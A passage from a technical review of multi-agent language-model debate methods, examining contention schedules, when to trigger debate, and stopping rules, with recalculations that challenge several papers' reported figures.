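MACI's ratings were on average 0.12 from neutral, compared with 0.38 for an unscheduled debate and 0.51 for the average of the two groups of readers. MACI also used fewer tokens (8,200 against 11,700). The saving again came from running fewer rounds (2.4 against 3.8), since MACI used slightly more tokens in each one.

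However, a rating's distance from neutral doesn't measure its accuracy. A program that rated every article 0 without reading it would get a perfect score, even on articles that both groups of readers considered slanted. Telling debaters to build on agreements pulls two opposed partisans towards the middle, which improves the score whether or not the ratings become more accurate. The result is evidence that MACI can narrow a gap between assigned positions, but not that the ratings are right.

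Chang and Chang list MACI's ratings for 31 of the articles, and these are on average about 0.7 from neutral, roughly six times the overall figure. They chose the articles to cover different outlets and degrees of partisan disagreement, so some difference is expected, but one this large raises another doubt.

### The dengue case

Readers can check the rules by hand using one published diagnosis debate. The patient's symptoms include a high fever, a rash, joint pain and pain behind the eyes, and the correct diagnosis is dengue fever. The last column of the table shows D, calculated from the debaters' stated probabilities.

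| Round | CL | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | D as published | D from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Dengue 60%, chikungunya 25%, Zika 15% | Viral infection 60%, autoimmune disease 20%, bacterial infection 15% | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.7 | Dengue 60%, chikungunya 25%, Zika 15% | Dengue 50%, chikungunya 30%, viral infection 20% | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Dengue 60%, chikungunya 35%, Zika 5% | Dengue 60%, chikungunya 35%, Zika 5% | 0.02 | 0.00 |

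Chang and Chang's figures contradict their explanation that the debate stopped after round 3 because disagreement had stopped falling relative to what remained. Disagreement fell by 0.19 from 0.56, and then by 0.35 from 0.37. Dividing the average fall (0.27) by the average starting level (0.465) gives a disagreement ratio of about 0.58, so the debate was removing, on average, more than half of the remaining disagreement per round. Both falls are also far above the 0.05 threshold in the appendix's test.

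Information gain had not plateaued either. With equal weights and 100 possible diagnoses, it was about 0.13 in round 2 and 0.06 in round 3, both above the 0.02 that Chang and Chang associate with a plateau.

The drops in CL are just as hard to explain. CL fell from 0.9 to 0.7 after round 1, when there could not yet have been two flat rounds. Under the one-round version of the rule, the moderator could have compared round 1 with the models' pre-debate predictions, so one flag is possible. But CL then fell to 0.5 after a round in which disagreement had dropped by a third.

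The published values of D also don't match the debaters' answers. In round 1 the debaters share no label, so D should be 1. Gemini's percentages add up to only 95, but D would still be at least 0.85 however the missing 5% was assigned. Weighting can't explain the gap either, because the weights must lie between 40% and 60% after one round, and a weighted divergence would then be at least 0.97 for answers with no label in common.

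The debate transcript gives a third set of values, 1.366, 0.905 and 0.059, although D cannot exceed 1. Multiplying them by 0.41 produces the published figures. Chang and Chang say the two sets may differ because of normalisation, but neither set matches their formula.

Stopping after round 3 was still sensible, since the debaters had given identical answers. A program that checked only whether their leading diagnoses matched would have stopped after round 2 with the same diagnosis, dengue. GPT-4o had named dengue at 60% confidence before any exchange, and its confidence was the same at the end. The debate moved Gemini from a vaguer answer to dengue. Dengue is a viral infection, so the two models disagreed less in round 1 than a D of 1 suggests.

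### The hepatitis case and the number of rounds

The other published diagnosis debate, between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, has the same pattern. CL fell from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 over four rounds, while disagreement fell from 0.22 to 0.12, 0.04 and 0.03. Here the first disagreement value is close to the 0.23 given by the formula. But a debate should start at a CL of 0.9 only if disagreement is at least 0.5, so this one should have started at 0.7 or 0.8, unless the models disagreed much more before the debate than in round 1.

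The fourth round was the first to count as flat under the appendix's threshold. CL had already dropped three times by then, and the debate ended without a second flat round. GPT-4o had again favoured the correct diagnosis, hepatitis C, from the start.

In both cases CL fell by exactly 0.2 after every round, as in a preset countdown. Two examples can't establish how the other debates ran, but the average number of rounds also raises the question of whether the countdown was preset. A round is flat only by comparison with an earlier one, so a debate can't have two flat rounds before round 3, or before round 2 if the predictions made before the debate count as a round. Yet the diagnosis debates averaged 2.7 rounds and the news debates 2.4. If none ended after round 1, at least 30% of the diagnosis debates and 60% of the news debates ended after round 2. Under the stopping rule, both rounds of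 those debates would have been flat.

The diagnosis results support lowering contention over the course of a debate, at least within MACI, but they don't show that the moderator's measurements need to control when that happens. The measurements may have contributed in other ways, since CRIT sets the weights and Q determines which arguments the debaters see.

### Why falling disagreement is weak evidence

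Chang and Chang present the fall in disagreement as a sign that the schedule works. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found the same kind of fall almost immediately in a panel of models that judged 291 candidate answers over four rounds. The share of unanimous verdicts was 39.5% before the judges saw one another's opinions, 95.2% after the first exchange, and then 98.6% and 99.3%. The first exchange produced 93% of the total rise.

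Applying the formula to the probabilities stated in the dengue debate shows a similar pattern, although diagnosing patients is a different task from judging candidates. Disagreement drops from 1 to 0.18 in the first exchange, which is 82% of the total fall. CL was still 0.7 at that point, a level that Chang and Chang describe as confrontational.

Lowering CL can also reduce the measured disagreement without improving the answer. In the check at constant levels, disagreement in round 1 averaged 0.46 at a CL of 0.9 and 0.22 at 0.1, while evidence overlap in the final round rose from 0.34 to 0.74. Both measures therefore change with the instruction to cooperate, even though evidence overlap is meant to expose forced agreement. If agreement rises after a moderator lowers CL, the agents may be doing little more than following that instruction.

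Changing the level also complicates stopping. If a debate stalls and the moderator lowers CL, disagreement should fall because of the new instruction. The disagreement ratio then rises, the flag clears, and the two-round count starts again. Lowering CL could therefore extend a debate that had nothing left to settle.

The closest independent evidence comes from Qian, who found that hostility changed debaters' replies much more than their answers. Researchers could also use Qian's method of intervening in recorded debates to test MACI's schedule. Changing only the CL at one turn, on questions with known answers, would isolate the effect of that change on accuracy.

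### The termination proof and the bandit scheduler

Chang and Chang also prove that MACI's debates terminate, assuming that in each round every debater moves part of the way towards the group's average belief, apart from random noise. If two debaters give the right answer probabilities of 80% and 20% and each moves halfway to the average, they end up at 65% and 35%. Repeating this shrinks the disagreement towards zero. The bound on the expected number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance for calling a signal flat.

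The same assumption rules out any benefit from debating. The average belief in the example stays at 50% however long the debate runs. The proof guarantees that the debaters will agree, but not that the answer will improve. The constant average resembles the martingale result of Choi, Zhu and Li, in which expected belief doesn't change either.

It also relies on a moderator that rejects updates that increase the spread of beliefs, and Chang and Chang say their implementation discards such updates. If both debaters are wrong and one finds the right answer in round 3, the spread increases, and the rule would discard the correction.

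For users who want the step sizes to adapt as well, Chang and Chang propose a bandit scheduler. A bandit is an algorithm that tries different actions and increasingly chooses those that have paid off. Here an action changes the CL step and the gate step, each by −0.2, 0 or +0.2, which makes nine combinations. The reward for a round is

0.5 × (rise in information gain) + 0.5 × (fall in disagreement) − λ × (tokens used / maximum tokens)

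where negative rises and falls count as zero and λ sets the price of tokens. Before each round, the scheduler excludes actions that would probably exceed the remaining budget. Among the others, it picks the one with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 × ln t / n)

where t is the round and n is how often it has tried that action. The second term favours actions with few trials.

Chang and Chang prove that the scheduler's total shortfall against the best single action grows no faster than √(K × T × ln T), for K actions and T rounds. This bound is useful when T is large. With nine actions and three rounds the expression is about 5.4, but rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can't exceed 3 for any scheduler. In three rounds, the scheduler couldn't try most of its actions once. To compare them all, it would have to carry its estimates over from one question to the next,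 but the published algorithm starts them at zero.

A more basic problem is that the reward is based on agreement, regardless of whether the answer is correct. If the debaters quickly converge on a mistake, the scheduler learns to repeat the choices that led to it. Chang and Chang used fixed step sizes for their main results, so those results don't test the scheduler.

### How far the results carry over

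The diagnosis test used 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that debate corrected, or concede more or less readily at a given CL. Chang and Chang acknowledge that they tuned the schedule, gates and thresholds on development data, and that they have not tested the method on mathematics, programming or factual questions.

Chang and Chang also acknowledge that MACI depends on capable judges. In 100 debates, replacing the main judge with one from another model family changed the winner in two or three. On 150 arguments, agreement among the judges was 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which they call tentatively acceptable. These checks show that strong models score arguments similarly. They don't test whether the scores are correct, and Chang and Chang leave comparison with human experts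 to future work.

MACI uses 2.7 times as many tokens as a single model. Each additional correct diagnosis takes about 204,000 tokens when compared with the 72.1% baseline, and about 264,000 when compared with GPT-4o's 73.4%. Either amount could be reasonable for a serious medical decision, but Chang and Chang suggest that a single model may be enough for routine work.

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2025) gives MACI a larger role in a system that coordinates language models, checks their reasoning and records earlier commitments. The system regulates the debate with a PID controller, a common engineering tool that responds to the current error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The paper's experiments cover causal judgement and a separate audit of whether a model's reasoning supports its answer, so they don't repeat the diagnosis test.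 No independent replication of MACI's results appears to have been published.

### Letting the debaters choose how to respond

*Analyze–Compose–Execute* (Gu, Wang et al., AAAI 2026) instead lets each debater decide in every round whether to cooperate. The paper criticizes two kinds of fixed debate. In convergent debate, such as Du's, debaters always revise in light of their peers' answers and may end up swapping answers indefinitely. In competitive debate, such as Liang's, they always defend their own answers, so if they all start out wrong, the final answer is wrong too.

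The ACE system has two debaters and an observer. Each debater gives an answer and a numbered list of reasons. The observer checks whether the answers match, sorts the reasons into similar and dissimilar ones, and decides whether the debate should end. If the debate continues, each debater decides whether to adapt its answer to its peer's, revise it independently or keep it, and whether to comment on the peer's answer.

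In one example, the task is to find a humorous edit of the film title "Rain Man". The debaters begin with "rains man" and "rain men", both wrong. In round 2, the first debater rethinks and switches to "ruin man", the correct option, while the second adopts "rains man", which the first has just given up. In round 3, the first keeps its answer, the second accepts it, and the observer ends the debate. Opposition here can rise as well as fall, with no set schedule, and the debaters can behave differently in the same round.

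With GPT-3.5, ACE averaged 61.0% on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Du's design scored 50.2%, Liang's 52.1%, and the best competing design 52.5%. The gain was largest on multi-step arithmetic, where ACE scored 65.9% and the next best design 36.2%. ACE scored slightly lower than Liang's design on the humorous edits.

Gu and colleagues ran a control that MACI lacks. They replaced the debaters' choices with random ones on four tasks, and accuracy fell by 16 to 24 points, so the choices matter within that system. But random behaviour is a weak baseline, since it did worse than all four fixed designs on three of those tasks and worse than two of them on the fourth. A harder test would compare the debaters' choices with using the single best combination of actions in every round.

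The numbered reasons may also explain part of ACE's overall lead. Gu and colleagues left out step-by-step prompts for all methods, but ACE's format makes the debaters write out their steps, which is known to help with arithmetic. They don't report results for a single model using the same format or for a majority vote, and they don't report token counts. With GPT-4, ACE's lead over the best fixed design shrank on three of the four tasks they tried. On date problems, for example, it fell from 17.8 points to 4.0.

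### Different starting strategies instead of opposition

Debaters can also start with different ideas without being told to disagree. In *Unfixing the Mental Set*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a model to write strategies for solving a problem. Each of three debaters follows its own strategy in round 1, and round 2 follows Du's design. This system, CMAD, also moves from exploration to consolidation, but it follows a fixed schedule and measures nothing between rounds.

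The strategy model learns without known answers. After each debate, a program treats the final majority answer as correct and keeps the solutions that reached it and differ enough from one another. Another model adjusts the original strategies to fit these solutions, and the strategy model trains on the results. Because this method depends on the majority being right, a mistake shared by most debaters can end up in the training data.

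CMAD beat Du's design in all 12 combinations of four models and three question sets, by 1.5 to 4.0 points. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 74.5% on the MATH competition problems, compared with 70.6% for ordinary debate. Further training raised this to 76.8% after five iterations.

Giving the debaters three ready-made strategies helped much less than giving them trained ones. With the ready-made strategies, GPT-4o-mini scored 70.6% on MATH, the same as in ordinary debate. On the GPQA science questions, it scored 42.1%, compared with 40.4% in ordinary debate and 44.3% with trained strategies. Most of CMAD's gain on MATH therefore comes from training the strategy model. It is unclear how much the second round adds, because the comparison doesn't include a token count or a vote among independent answers that use the trained strategies.

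## Choosing which questions to debate

MACI sets a starting CL for each case but still debates every case. In other systems, a program examines one or two initial answers, then either returns an answer immediately or starts a debate.

Most debates don't change whether the answer is right. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025) compared single answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash with a Liang-style debate on the MedQA medical questions. In every 100 questions, debate corrected about 12 answers and spoiled about 7. Another 70 were right both times, and the rest were wrong both times. Debating every question raised accuracy from 76.6% to 81.9%, but debating only the questions it corrected would have raised accuracy to 88.5%.

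Choosing questions perfectly would require knowing both whether the first answer is wrong and whether debate would correct it. The signals in use mostly provide evidence about whether the first answer is wrong.

### Confidence in the first answer

*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's confidence to decide which questions to debate. In its system, DOWN, one model answers, and the program averages the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. If the average is above a threshold, that answer is final. Otherwise two more debaters answer, and all three revise after reading the others' answers and confidence scores. When a provider hides token probabilities, the model states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.

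When debate ends in a vote, a question takes one model call if it isn't debated and six if it is, so the share of questions debated is (average calls − 1)/5. The table gives results first for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, and then for StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated intermediate steps.

| Model | Share debated (%) | Single answer (%) | Always debating (%) | DOWN (%) |
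|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 / 31 | 42.95 / 70.74 | 44.56 / 70.08 | 45.51 / 71.18 |
| Ministral 8B | 10 / 43 | 51.06 / 67.69 | 48.54 / 70.74 | 53.71 / 68.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 / 18 | 55.75 / 78.17 | 57.32 / 79.04 | 57.09 / 80.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4 / 1.4 | 56.33 / 80.35 | 57.28 / 80.35 | 57.80 / 82.53 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6 / 33 | 57.80 / 78.40 | 58.69 / 79.91 | 59.39 / 77.73 |

DOWN matches or beats constant debate in most of these tests with far fewer model calls, but debate can't have produced all of its gains. With Llama 3.3 70B, DOWN used debate on about three of the 229 StrategyQA questions and got five more right than the single model. On MuSR, it used debate on about three of 756 questions and got about 11 more right. DOWN keeps its first answer when it skips debate, so its first answers must have been better than the baseline's, perhaps because the prompts differed.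 With Llama 3.1 8B on StrategyQA, DOWN got one more question right than the single model.

DOWN's confidence threshold is another weakness. Eo and colleagues chose between 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 by comparing accuracy and the share of debates skipped, which requires questions with known answers. When Fan and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.8 for MedQA, DOWN scored 79.2%, about halfway between the scores for a single answer and for debating every question. They also found that wrong answers often received high confidence scores.

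A model's average confidence over a whole response mostly reflects routine wording. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim et al., 2026) introduces LASE, a system that looks only at the tokens of the final answer. It starts a debate when the probability of the least probable token falls below a threshold or when the model's uncertainty at any token is too high. The first criterion was tested on 2,000 answers to MATH500 problems. Answers whose least probable token had a probability below 0.50 were right 50.9% of the time, compared with 85.5% for those at 0.99 or above, so the signal is informative but misses some wrong answers.

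In a LASE debate, a lead model consults peers one at a time, first one that challenges its answer and then one that supports it, until it is confident. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, LASE scored 87.2% on MATH500 using about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote among seven answers scored 86.4% using 5,200, and ordinary debate scored 74.8% using 11,800. LASE solved only four more problems than the vote, but it used about a fifth of the tokens.

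But some of the baselines look too low. GPT-4.1-mini on its own scored 73.0% on MATH500 but 79.8% on a set containing only the hardest MATH problems. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the same model at 87.8% on MATH500. The answer-extraction program may have misread some correct answers, which would also make the model look more overconfident than it is.

Yoa and colleagues prove that LASE beats a single answer by at least the share of questions debated × ρ × δ, where ρ is the chance that a consulted peer has the right answer and δ is the resulting gain in accuracy. They assume that consulting peers does no harm on average when none of them is right. This assumption is doubtful because *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* found that debaters most often gave up a right answer when no peer shared it.

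### A classifier that looks for hesitation

iMAD asks for more than a confidence score. A model answers step by step, then has to argue against its own answer, and finally gives its choice and a confidence score for each side. A program extracts 41 features from the question and response, such as readability, counts of nouns and verbs, and hedging words. A small neural network turns these into a score, and a score below 0.7 triggers a debate. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two other question sets, so it needed no answers from the test questions.

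The table gives accuracy in percent and tokens per question, counting tokens read as well as generated.

| Question set | Share debated (%) | Single answer | Vote among five | Always debating | iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 13.5 | 76.6 / 653 | 77.3 / 3,482 | 81.9 / 4,034 | 82.0 / 1,300 |
| MMLU | 7.5 | 86.8 / 764 | 88.2 / 3,772 | 89.5 / 3,348 | 89.2 / 1,010 |
| GSM8K | 21.9 | 71.3 / 618 | 74.5 / 3,622 | 76.4 / 3,446 | 84.8 / 1,025 |

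On MedQA, iMAD used 68% fewer tokens than debating every question. The 92% saving that Fan and colleagues highlight is relative to GroupDebate, a larger system with five debaters in subgroups.

The 13.5-point gain over a single answer on GSM8K is also unlikely to be typical. Liu and colleagues measured Gemini 2.0 Flash alone at 95.6%, 24 points above the baseline reported by Fan and colleagues, who capped responses at 512 tokens. The cap may have cut some solutions short. In that case, the debates corrected errors that the model wouldn't normally make.

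On MedQA, iMAD was about as accurate as debating every question, because the debates it skipped would have corrected 4.8 wrong answers per 100 questions but made 4.9 right answers wrong.

Fan and colleagues say the classifier finds errors that debate can correct, although its training labels record only whether the first answer was right. They reason that confidently argued mistakes are hard to correct, so signs of hesitation should identify the correctable ones. The results support this reasoning. On MedQA, debate corrected 88% of the wrong answers that iMAD sent to it, and would have corrected only 31% of those that iMAD kept.

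### Agreement between two different models

A program can also compare two independent answers, which requires neither token probabilities nor a trained classifier. In the first of HCP-MAD's three stages, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B each answer the question, and if their answers match, that answer is final.

If they disagree, the same two models debate. Each sees both previous answers, and the prompt allows it to change its answer only if it finds a specific error in its reasoning. The debate ends when the models agree, when one of two warning signs appears, or after four rounds, counting the independent answers as round 1.

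Unresolved questions go to five more agents. Two solve the problem from scratch, three review a summary of the debate, and all five vote. If the two fresh solvers agree with each other, each of their votes counts as 4/3. The extra weight only breaks ties, since three reviewers who agree can still outvote them.

| Stage that settled the question | Share of MMLU questions (%) | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
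|---|---|---|---|
| First agreement | 80.12 | 92.16 | 980 |
| Two-model debate | 14.31 | 64.29 | 5,695 |
| Five-agent vote | 5.57 | 62.20 | 6,736 |

Overall accuracy on MMLU was 86.3%, with an average of 1,977 tokens per question. (Another of Liu and colleagues' tables gives 1,709 tokens for the same settings.)

Agreement fails as a signal when both models give the same wrong answer. This happened on about 6% of MMLU questions and accounted for nearly half of HCP-MAD's errors there. The models scored 76.8% and 77.6% individually, so if they erred independently and chose evenly among three wrong options, they would share a wrong answer on fewer than 2% of questions. The actual rate is more than three times as high, even though different companies built the models. Using copies of one model lowered HCP-MAD's accuracy to 82.8%.

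Debate would have corrected few of these shared mistakes, however. When Liu and colleagues removed the early exit, so that debate continued even after agreement, the models answered one more of the 1,474 MMLU questions correctly and used twice as many tokens. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, accuracy fell from 54.0% to 51.5%.

Averaged over six question sets, HCP-MAD scored 82.5% using 2,137 tokens per question. Du's design with Qwen scored 79.0% using 6,111 tokens, and a vote among three Qwen answers scored 78.1% using 1,376. With a newer pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, HCP-MAD's lead over a vote among three answers from the better model shrank from 4.4 points to 1.8. About three quarters of the 1.8-point lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions.

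Some of the lead may also come from mixing models rather than from debate. In the closest test of this, Liu and colleagues sent disputed questions straight to the five voters. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points on MMLU but rose by one question on GPQA-Diamond. They report that this version used 6,609 tokens per MMLU question, which is hard to believe. That average implies about 29,000 tokens per disputed question, but a question that passes through all three stages uses fewer than 7,000.

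### Swaps and deadlocks

The two warning signs are swaps and deadlocks in the pair's answers. In a swap, the debaters trade answers, so AB becomes BA and then AB again. In a deadlock, neither changes its answer, so the answers stay AB. A counter for each pattern rises by one when the pattern continues and returns to zero when it breaks. When either counter reaches two, the debate ends and the vote begins. These rules are a simple form of the stability tests that other systems apply between rounds.

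In a published example of a deadlock, two debaters are asked how many hours a man spends writing letters each week. One answers 6 and the other 3 for three rounds. Four of the five voters then choose 3, the correct answer. The published example of a swap doesn't follow the rule, because the debaters exchange 12 and 8 in round 2 but repeat the same two answers in round 3. The log may contain a misprint.

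The two rules can save at most one round, because neither can end a debate before round 3 and the limit is four rounds. Liu and colleagues report that "adaptive stopping" reduced the average tokens per question on MMLU from 2,753 to 1,977. Only a fifth of the questions reach the debate, so the saving is about 3,900 tokens per debate, more than one round would use. Most of it probably comes from stopping when the debaters agree, which Liu and colleagues also count as adaptive stopping.

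Debaters can also swap answers shortly before reaching the right one. HCP-MAD would have ended the paint-mixing debate in *From Soliloquy to Agora* after the second swap, one exchange before the teams agreed on the right answer. The rules also don't detect debaters who keep changing their answers without agreeing, as in one GPQA debate whose answers ran BD, DB, AD, CB.

Shortening every debate worked about as well as watching for these signs. HCP-MAD scored 86.0% on MMLU and 55.1% on GPQA-Diamond with a limit of two rounds, compared with 86.3% and 50.0% with a limit of six.

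### Debating only the disputed parts of an answer

When an answer has many parts, a system can limit debate to the parts in dispute. *SMADE-IE* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this to information extraction, which includes finding the names in a text and labelling each as a person, an organisation or another type. A router model first estimates how difficult the text is and which types it contains. For an easy text, one agent extracts everything and a second checks the result. For a harder one, a separate agent looks for each relevant type, and another reviews the types the router left out.

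A debate starts only if agents give the same phrase different types, for example if one labels "Amazon" a person and another an organisation. A scoring model keeps the two best-supported types, and the agents for those two argue. The system accepts undisputed labels without debate, so a wrong label stands if only one agent proposes it.

On DocRED, a dataset for extracting relations between names, SMADE-IE used 3,240 tokens per text, 85% fewer than the 21,784 used by CrossAgentIE, an earlier debate system. On REDFM, where the task was to extract names, it used 15% fewer tokens. SMADE-IE was also more accurate at extracting names, with an average F1 score of 57.3 compared with 46.0 for CrossAgentIE. F1 weights precision and recall equally, and the version used here gives credit for partly matching phrases.

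Much of the token saving probably comes from running fewer agents, since DocRED has 32 relation types and an average text contains 1.6 of them. Huang and colleagues don't report how many tokens are saved by skipping debates alone. The remaining debates seem useful, since removing debate from a version that always used the separate agents lowered F1 in all four tests, by 0.9 to 5.4 points.

### What skipping is worth

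The value of skipping debate depends on how many questions the selector skips and how many of those have wrong first answers. In the running example, one answer uses 700 tokens and a two-round debate among three debaters uses 8,700, so debating all of 100 questions uses 870,000 tokens. A selector that reads one answer first saves 8,000 tokens for every question it skips.

Suppose debating the skipped questions would correct 30% of the wrong answers and make 2% of the right ones wrong, and that a right answer is again worth 300,000 tokens.

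| Questions skipped | Wrong among those skipped (%) | Tokens saved | Change in right answers | Net value (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 400,000 | +0.20 | +460,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 400,000 | −0.60 | +220,000 |
| 50 | 20 | 400,000 | −2.20 | −260,000 |
| 80 | 5 | 640,000 | +0.32 | +736,000 |
| 80 | 10 | 640,000 | −0.96 | +352,000 |
| 80 | 20 | 640,000 | −3.52 | −416,000 |

Skipping debate is worthwhile as long as fewer than 14.6% of the answers left undebated are wrong. LASE's most confident answers would fall just under that limit, since 14.5% of them were wrong. Skipping more questions at the same error rate only makes the gain or loss larger.

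In practice, the error rate rises as a selector skips more questions, because it has to accept less certain answers. Suppose it can skip 50 questions with 5% wrong or 80 with 10% wrong. Both choices are worthwhile, but the first is better by 108,000 tokens. Of the additional 30 answers, 5.5 are wrong, an error rate of 18%, so those questions would have been worth debating. A designer should set the threshold by the error rate of the last questions skipped, not the average across all skipped questions.

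The limit also depends on how often debate corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. About 18% of the answers iMAD kept on MedQA were wrong, but skipping those debates did not lower accuracy because they would have spoiled 7% of the right answers. If debate could correct only 5% of the skipped errors, skipping in the example would not lower accuracy unless more than two thirds of the answers were wrong. Debate may correct similarly few of the mistakes that models share. When Liu and colleagues had their two models debate the MMLU questions on which they already agreed, the debates added one right answer and used about 2.9 million tokens.

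## Stopping when the answers settle

A program can shorten a debate by checking the answers after each round and stopping when they no longer change. The simplest rules stop the debate when all the agents agree, and the most elaborate fit a statistical model to the whole group. All of these rules rest on the assumption that more debate won't improve the answers once they have settled.

The invented debate below shows how the rules differ. Five debaters have up to four rounds to answer a question whose correct answer is 12. The token counts again assume a 200-token question, 500-token answers and debaters that read only the previous round.

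| Round | Debater 1 | Debater 2 | Debater 3 | Debater 4 | Debater 5 | Tokens so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 3,500 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 19,500 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 35,500 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 51,500 |

### Unanimity

If aᵢ(t) is debater i's answer in round t, and there are n debaters, the unanimity rule stops the debate after the first round in which

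a₁(t) = a₂(t) = … = aₙ(t)

In the example, debater 4 never gives up 12. This single holdout keeps the debate running to its four-round limit, and a majority vote then returns 15.

Holdouts like this are uncommon. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), debates that had to end in consensus needed only one or two rounds on the MMLU knowledge test. When debaters could approve several answers at once, the same readiness to agree led them to approve so many that the answers often tied. Well over half of those debates reached the five-round limit without a decision.

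*Exchange-of-Thought* (2023) describes two looser rules. One stops the debate as soon as a majority agrees, which in the example happens in round 1. The other removes any model that gives the same answer twice in a row. It would remove debaters 1, 2 and 4 after round 2, including the only one that had the right answer from the start.

### A judge's decision to end

In Liang's design, described in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, a judge reads the debate history H after every round and returns

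J(H) = true if the debate has produced a solution, and false otherwise

The debate ends when J(H) is true. The judge reads the arguments as well as the answers, so it can choose an answer that most debaters reject. If debater 3's argument for 12 convinces the judge in round 2, the debate ends with the right answer after 19,500 tokens, plus 7,900 for the judge's reading. But a flawed argument for 15 could convince the judge just as early.

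On the translation task, Liang and colleagues compared letting the judge decide when to stop with making it extract an answer after the same number of rounds for every sentence. One round gave the best quality of any fixed length, but letting the judge decide did better. Extra rounds therefore seem to have lowered quality on average while improving the sentences for which the judge requested them. Those sentences also had lower human ratings, which suggests they were harder. The comparison is imperfect because the judge gets a different instruction when it has to extract an answer than when it decides whether to continue.

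It also gives the judge two jobs, ending the debate and choosing the translation. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) tests these jobs separately for a moderator trained to do both. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the MATH500 problems was 35.8% when the moderator did both, compared with 29.4% when it only decided when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer, and 28.0% when it only chose the answer after a fixed three rounds.

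The judge's ability matters too. When Liang and colleagues replaced a GPT-3.5 judge with the weaker Vicuna-13B, the COMET translation score fell from 84.4 to 83.2. They also found that a GPT-4 judge usually preferred GPT-4's translations to GPT-3.5's, by 136 to 52 when GPT-4 argued the negative side and by 120 to 77 when it argued the affirmative. They call this preference bias, although GPT-4 was also the better translator.

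### An unchanged majority

A program can do without a judge by following the most common answer, m(t). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, call a debate stable when this answer survives two successive transitions between rounds:

m(t) = m(t − 1) = m(t − 2)

In the example, 15 leads in rounds 1, 2 and 3, so the debate ends after round 3 with the wrong answer.

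The rule checks several rounds because a majority can be temporary. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13. The majority answer, 17, is wrong, and after more discussion the majority answer becomes 13. But the rule ignores the size of the majority, so it treats a persistent three-to-two split like full agreement.

### Low entropy and few switches

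Wang, Li and colleagues also tested a stricter rule that measures how divided the debaters are and how many have just changed their answers. For the first part it uses entropy, H, which MACI applies to the debaters' combined probabilities. Here H applies to the shares of debaters giving each answer. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0, when all the debaters agree, to ln n, when all n give different answers. The rule combines it with the number of debaters that switched answers since the previous round:

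U = H/(2 ln n) + switches/(2n)

Each term ranges from 0 to 0.5, so U ranges from 0 to 1. A round is quiet if the majority answer is unchanged and U is below a threshold, which Wang, Li and colleagues set at 1/3. The debate ends after two quiet rounds in a row.

| Round | Split | Entropy H | Switches | U | Quiet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3–2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.41 | No |
| 3 | 4–1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.26 | Yes |
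| 4 | 4–1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.16 | Yes |

This rule ends the example debate after round 4. It uses 16,000 more tokens than the majority rule and returns the same wrong answer. A vote in round 1 would have returned that answer using 3,500 tokens.

Huang and colleagues' information-extraction system, SMADE-IE, also checks for stability. It stops a debate when one label is very likely to be ahead of its rival or when the label probabilities barely change between rounds. However, it gives less and less weight to arguments that opponents have repeatedly weakened. This makes the probabilities move less as the debate goes on, so some of the stability comes from the scoring.

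### Modelling the number of correct judges

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) use a more elaborate test for panels of model judges that debate one another. Seven copies of one model first give independent verdicts on the same material (round 0), then read one another's verdicts and reasons and revise for up to ten rounds.

In four of the six question sets, the task is to pick the better of two responses. JudgeBench and LLMBar use text, while MLLM-Judge and JudgeAnything include images. The task in TruthfulQA is to pick the true answer from three, and in part of BIG-Bench it is to judge whether statements about sport are plausible.

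The test tracks S, how many of the seven judges are right. If every judge had the same chance of being right on every question and they erred independently, S would follow a binomial distribution. If that chance were 50%, all seven would be right on only one question in 128. In reality they are all right, or all wrong, far more often, because some questions are easy for every judge and others mislead them all.

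A Beta-Binomial distribution allows for this by letting the chance of being right, ψ, vary from question to question. Two parameters, α and β, control how it varies. The average chance is α/(α + β), and when both parameters are small, ψ is usually close to 0 or 1. With α = β = 1, the average is still 50%, but all seven judges are right on one question in eight.

Hu and colleagues combine two of these distributions in a mixture:

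S(t) ~ w × BB(7, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) × BB(7, α₂, β₂)

One part can describe questions that the judges mostly get right, and the other can describe questions they mostly get wrong, with w as the share of questions in the first part. The mixture is time-varying because a program estimates all five parameters afresh after each round. It uses expectation-maximisation, which estimates how likely each question is to belong to each part, adjusts the parameters to match, and repeats both steps until the fit barely improves.

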